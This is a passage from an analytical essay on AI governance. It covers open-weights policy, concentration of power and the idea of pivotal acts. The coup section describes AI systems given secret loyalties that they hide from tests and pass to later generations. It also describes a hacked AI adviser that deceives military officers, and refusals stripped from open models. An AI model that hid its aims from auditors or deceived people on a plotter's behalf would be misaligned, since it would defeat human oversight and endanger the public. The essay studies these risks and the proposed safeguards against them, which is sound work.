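If repeating a result keeps getting cheaper, a lasting restriction that covers only large companies today would have to cover small ones later, and eventually households. This is why Toner would use restrictions only to gain time to prepare defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that nonproliferation is close to unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, everyone depends on them, and a flaw in one model can affect many people at once. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

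One of their examples is fraudulent email. A model helping to write a persuasive message usually can't tell whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so refusing is of little use. An email filter or a bank's fraud department has more evidence. This is a good argument about fraud, because society can survive many failures. It is less convincing about a pathogen, because people are already infected by the time a hospital has any evidence.

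Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is a noble aim but won't be enough. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against, possibly biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may with software, they expect a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has repaired yet. There is decent evidence for such a period, but the bolder claim that some technology will be too hard to defend against is a prediction, and much of their support for it comes from what superintelligence might invent.

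The two approaches can work together. If a four-month lag leaves defenders exposed for five months, a restriction that delayed the open model by another six months would remove that exposure, even though the model would still spread eventually. The delay would not shorten the exposure if defenders started work only after the model came out.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 a large part of the technology industry came out against restrictions on open models. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) started with 25 companies and organisations as signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, which criticises both sides of the dispute. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says that Microsoft organised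 the letter and that OpenAI signed later.

Much of the letter is about competition and American leadership, but it also makes an argument about safety. When attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix their own weaknesses. Closed models aren't automatically safe, because they can be stolen and outsiders can't see when they fail. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model and improve its safeguards.

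The letter concedes its opponents' main point, that once a company releases a model's weights, they are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban and calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but nobody can recall released weights, so a hundred thousand people may have downloaded a model before its harms are demonstrated.

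Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #179 Part 2* that the letter borrows an argument from open source software, where many people can read and repair the code, and that most of this argument doesn't apply to model weights. The letter's claim about making AI safer also omits the ways in which open models are more dangerous. He thinks a sufficiently advanced open model is unsafe and can't be made safe, because anyone can easily remove its restrictions. One might still decide that releasing it was worth the risk.

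He expected open models to match Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a year. That would leave people two realistic options, repairing enough software in time or accepting the damage, and he expected a mixture of both. People would then face the same choice again with the next capability. He also thinks openness could cause people to lose their freedom. If a dangerous model is already on everyone's computers, a government that wants to prevent a disaster has to watch everyone, so not releasing the model would have been less intrusive.

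This is probably the best reply to people who support open weights because they fear surveillance. But it assumes that the government would otherwise have left people alone, and that open models will become dangerous enough to justify watching everyone. Mowshowitz thinks most supporters of open weights don't expect AI to get that capable, and wishes they would say so.

The letter's strongest point is about defenders, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed that they don't always need the weights. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal to let researchers examine the inside of a model without putting it online, though this carries some risk of a leak. Such arrangements favour whoever the company selects. A small hospital may not be selected, and may not be allowed to send patient data to an outside service.

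American lawmakers have found it hard to write rules that cover open models. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Nobody can shut down an open model, and Mowshowitz notes that the bill in effect exempts open models. He says no law can both let people publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

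Hardly anyone is openly asking for a full ban on open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten. Parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights because the best ones are Chinese, but they have stopped short of a ban. Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would allow a release only after the developer had dealt with the dangers the tests revealed.

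Supporters of open weights also say that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is partly right, because a ban wouldn't affect copies that criminals already have. But established companies train the leading open models, and most of them would obey a law against publishing the next one, although an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

Any lasting restriction therefore needs China's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues think China has its own reasons to cooperate, since terrorists with a virologist's skills would threaten it as much as the United States. They compare this to the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure Russia's nuclear material because neither country wanted it to go missing. But Russia gave up very little by securing its uranium, while China would have to tell its AI companies to stop giving away the models that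 made them famous.

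## Keeping AGI in few hands and the danger of concentrated power

Treaties, chip registries and bans on open weights are meant to keep AGI in few hands. If they succeeded, a cult or a lone murderer would find it much harder to get it. But the few who had AGI would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and one of them might use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Such AI would be considerably more capable than AGI.

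### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers willing to help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have even an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought thinks AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

An army's AI might be openly loyal to one person. A government in a crisis might rush to buy robot soldiers and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because the head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army and people may not trust a machine to decide that an order is illegal. A head of state who then used the robots for a coup wouldn't need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions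 that kept the others from intervening.

AI could also be secretly loyal to one person, most likely the head of a leading AI company. That person could replace the company's researchers with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. The army would test it, but by then the AI might be good at hiding its loyalty from tests. Researchers can already train models to deceive people about their intentions, though this deception is still basic and easy to detect.

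Finally, a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Fewer companies can afford to compete as training costs rise, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, executives could demand a version without restrictions, and once AI does the research, most employees no longer need access to the best models. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which involves no robots, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells every officer that the coup has broad support and is already over.

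These scenarios are invented, and two of the three dangers require armies or governments to adopt AI on a large scale. But power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned that a small elite might gain control gradually.

Forethought's proposed safeguards include these:

- Developers train AI to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
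- Armies buy AI from several independent projects, so that one corrupt supplier isn't enough.
- No single person commands enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.
- Outside auditors examine a model's internals, training data and code for hidden aims.
- Developers record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep it in several places, so that tampering shows.

A powerful enough leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought admits this, but replies that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that a leader can't remove some safeguards alone. For example, a government can't change the terms on which a company sells it AI without the company's consent. The point about opportunity is plausible, but the one about contracts is weaker because a government can take over a company.

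If one project is far ahead, auditors may not have an AI good enough to find what it has hidden. Auditing therefore works best when rivals' AIs are about as capable as the one being audited.

### One premise, opposite advice

The argument about coups and the argument about small actors both start from the idea that obedient AI can replace human helpers, who might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. But the argument about small actors supports having few holders of AGI, while the argument about coups supports having more.

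The arguments for spreading AGI and for restricting it can both be right, because they are about different crimes. Forethought writes that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, since others could keep it in check. Zuckerberg says much the same. This is a good argument about coups, because a coup leader has to defeat or frighten everyone who would resist him, and each person with comparable AI is another obstacle. It doesn't carry over to releasing a pathogen, because the attacker doesn't have to defeat anybody.

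Spreading AGI to more holders lowers the risk that one of them seizes power but raises the risk of other catastrophes. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose a single holder has a 20% chance of seizing power, and this chance is inversely proportional to the number of holders. Suppose each holder also has a 0.1% chance of causing some other catastrophe.

| Holders | Chance that someone seizes power | Chance of another catastrophe | Sum |
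|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 63% | 63% |

The best number of holders here is about 14, the square root of 0.2/0.001. A single holder would be best only if each additional holder had more than about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a million would be best only if that chance were about one in five trillion.

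The weak point in the argument for spreading AGI more widely is its assumption that every holder is an equal check on power. Who the holders are matters as well as how many there are. Fourteen laboratories that all answer to one president might restrain him no better than one laboratory would, and a million hobbyists with small models might not restrain a general at all.

People defend at least five arrangements that would limit the number of holders or what they can do:

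| Arrangement | Who could abuse it | Who could stop them | Does it prevent later spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act by the first holder | The first holder | Its own government beforehand, perhaps nobody afterwards | Yes, while the holder keeps enforcing it |
| A moratorium that a coalition with AGI enforces | The member governments | The other members | Yes, while the coalition lasts |
| Several closed laboratories under outside checks | Executives and officials | Rival laboratories, auditors, courts and legislatures | It slows theft and publication |
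| AI that many can use but that refuses catastrophic requests | Anyone with a version that doesn't refuse | Whoever shares control of the model | Not by itself |
| No AGI for now | Governments that cheat or misuse their inspection powers | Other governments | Yes, while inspectors can keep up |

### A pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act because he thinks that if the first developer of AGI doesn't stop the others, one of them will soon destroy the world. The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity may need a large change of course, but doesn't want one laboratory to plan it alone. Critch (2022) argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that such a plan does harm long before anyone has AGI. Other laboratories will fear that the planner might destroy the world by mistake, so they will hurry to get AGI first. The planner also has to hire people who are willing to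 violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against him. A laboratory that meant to stop AGI from spreading could therefore end up leaking it.

Critch would prefer what he calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down machines running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

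Those are reasonable questions about Critch's simplified example, but they don't address his point that a plan to attack rivals, whether secret or open, makes those rivals more dangerous now. A process that needs several institutions also gives each of them a chance to refuse, whereas a pivotal act is meant to be something nobody can prevent.

Burning the world's GPUs once, Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, wouldn't be enough, because factories could make more. The first holder of AGI would have to keep watching everyone else, which amounts to governing them in at least this respect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a world government even if nobody had planned a pivotal act. The people who run the project decide whom its AGI obeys. If the AGI improves itself very quickly, they may soon be able to disarm every other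 country.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more force and can take control of the company first. If so, a laboratory planning a pivotal act is probably planning it for its government. Other countries could still threaten the leading country with war or refuse to supply the equipment it needs to make chips. All this depends on a fast and concentrated leap in capability, which Forethought says present evidence cannot rule out. If progress is slower, the first holder of AGI is less able to abuse its power or to stop others.

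### A coalition of states

Herd hopes that the few governments with AGI will see the danger, declare a moratorium on anyone else building AGI, and use their own AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would share the benefits widely so that other countries had a reason to accept the moratorium. These governments could abuse their position together, but one acting alone would face others that also have AGI.

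Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* shows how detailed the rules of such a coalition might have to be. Unlike in Herd's plan, the members build AGI together. They ban all other frontier training, at first by requiring approval for runs above 10^27 operations. The nine founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

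The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just over the two thirds of votes required. Any four founders could block the United States on a major decision.

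An American president might ignore the vote. To guard against this, the plan would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The plan acknowledges that the United States might not accept this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other eight founders would then be unable to shut down America's share.

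Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global vote, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is some reason to be careful about whom to include, although 31% is still a lot of people. A coalition of democracies would leave most of humanity with little say, and an excluded government might steal the weights or bomb a data centre to avoid being ruled by the members. Forethought therefore wants non-members to receive a share of the profits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

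The plan is unfinished. It is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes most of its work as closer to work in progress. The author has since become more hesitant about the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### One laboratory or several

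In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the comparison comes down to racing, power and security.

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, but China might speed up in response. Rivals can also push one another to be safer, for example by exposing each other's mistakes. Forethought doesn't know which effect would be larger.

The comparison is clearer on concentration of power, where a single project seems more dangerous than several. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, little commercial reason to share its best models, and closer ties to the president. Its founders could write rules to limit its power, but the project might ignore them once it had that power.

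Keeping AGI from small actors depends most on security. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, though it would also be a more tempting target. If each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10%. Merging the five would reduce this to 2% if thieves tried no harder, but would not reduce it at all if the extra attention raised the single project's risk to 10%. Forethought expects centralisation to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which would have the strongest motive to try harder. It also thinks the American government could provide or require good enough security at several laboratories.

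The paper concludes, with little confidence, that one project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. It also suggests that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

To keep AGI from small actors, the laboratories also have to keep their model weights private. Competition makes this harder, because a company that is behind may publish its weights to win users.

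### AI that refuses, and no AGI at all

Both arguments assume obedient AI, so an AI that refuses to help with mass murder or a coup would weaken them, provided it refuses its own developers as well as its customers. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested AI that follows the law and its company's rules, whatever the chief executive says, and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such AI would provide some of the protection that now comes from soldiers and employees who are reluctant to take part.

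It is harder for an AI model to refuse to help with a coup than to refuse to help with a pathogen. Forethought notes that some of the work involved in a coup looks just like legal lobbying, and might seem suspicious only to someone who reviewed many conversations together. AI companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, with few safeguards, for their own employees. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use one, or not training them at all.

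Wide access to an AI that refuses harmful requests doesn't stop anyone from building one without those safeguards. This approach protects against small actors only while the AI's weights stay secret and nobody publishes a comparable model. While both conditions hold, it gives most people the benefits of AGI without relying on their good intentions.

The remaining option is for nobody to have AGI yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with an American national project, light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage, and conclude that only a halt avoids unacceptable risk. Their main reason is that developers would lose control of the AI, a danger that premise 3 sets aside. But a halt would also help if AI were perfectly obedient, because neither the murderer nor the general would have an AGI to use.

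According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments should start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere. They could build it without first agreeing to use it. Specialised AI for medicine could continue during a halt, though people would go without whatever only AGI could provide, perhaps for decades.

Someone has to control the off switch, and a government could misuse it to shut down a domestic critic's AI company or hold back other countries while secretly continuing its own work. MIRI concedes that any safe path gives fewer parties control over AI. It considers the risk of dictatorship fairly low if many countries build the off switch together, and more severe if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead.

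This is a good reason to prefer an early halt to Herd's later one. Inspectors who enforce a ban before AGI exists have the same kinds of power governments have now. If the enforcers have AGI and nobody else does, the people they inspect have little protection against them.

### Building, running and using

Building, running and using AGI could each involve a different number of people or groups. For example, one project could build it, ten companies could run it, and a billion people could use it. Forethought suggests a version in which a central project does only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access.

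This would let small actors use AGI without being able to alter it, and users could choose between sellers. It would also limit what the central project could do with its monopoly on building AGI. Forethought also suggests requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, so that its lead can't grow too large.

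But each company that receives the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, and could itself train away the refusals. If the central project has hidden a loyalty in the model, all ten companies may pass it on to their customers. Competition between the companies won't reveal the loyalty unless they can examine the training as well as the finished model.

Several parties can also share control over running an AGI. Under Forethought's international plan, the founding members would encrypt the weights and each keep a share of the key, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. This method encodes the key as a number on a curve and gives each member one point on that curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it, while five reveal nothing about the key. With nine members, six would have to cooperate to unlock the weights, and any four could prevent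 it.

This is useful protection against a single government or thief, but the computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls those computers might be able to copy the weights. The scheme also doesn't stop an outsider from training another AGI, and more outsiders will do so as training gets cheaper. Keeping the number of builders small therefore still requires a way to enforce a ban.

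Wide use does not create a balance of power either. A billion people who rent AGI from one owner can use it to do their work and repair their software, but if the owner decides to seize power, he can cut them off or make their AGI refuse to help them resist. Naam and Zuckerberg would rightly say that those people still depend on him. Giving each person a copy that nobody can switch off would end that dependence, but it would also give a copy to anyone planning a massacre.
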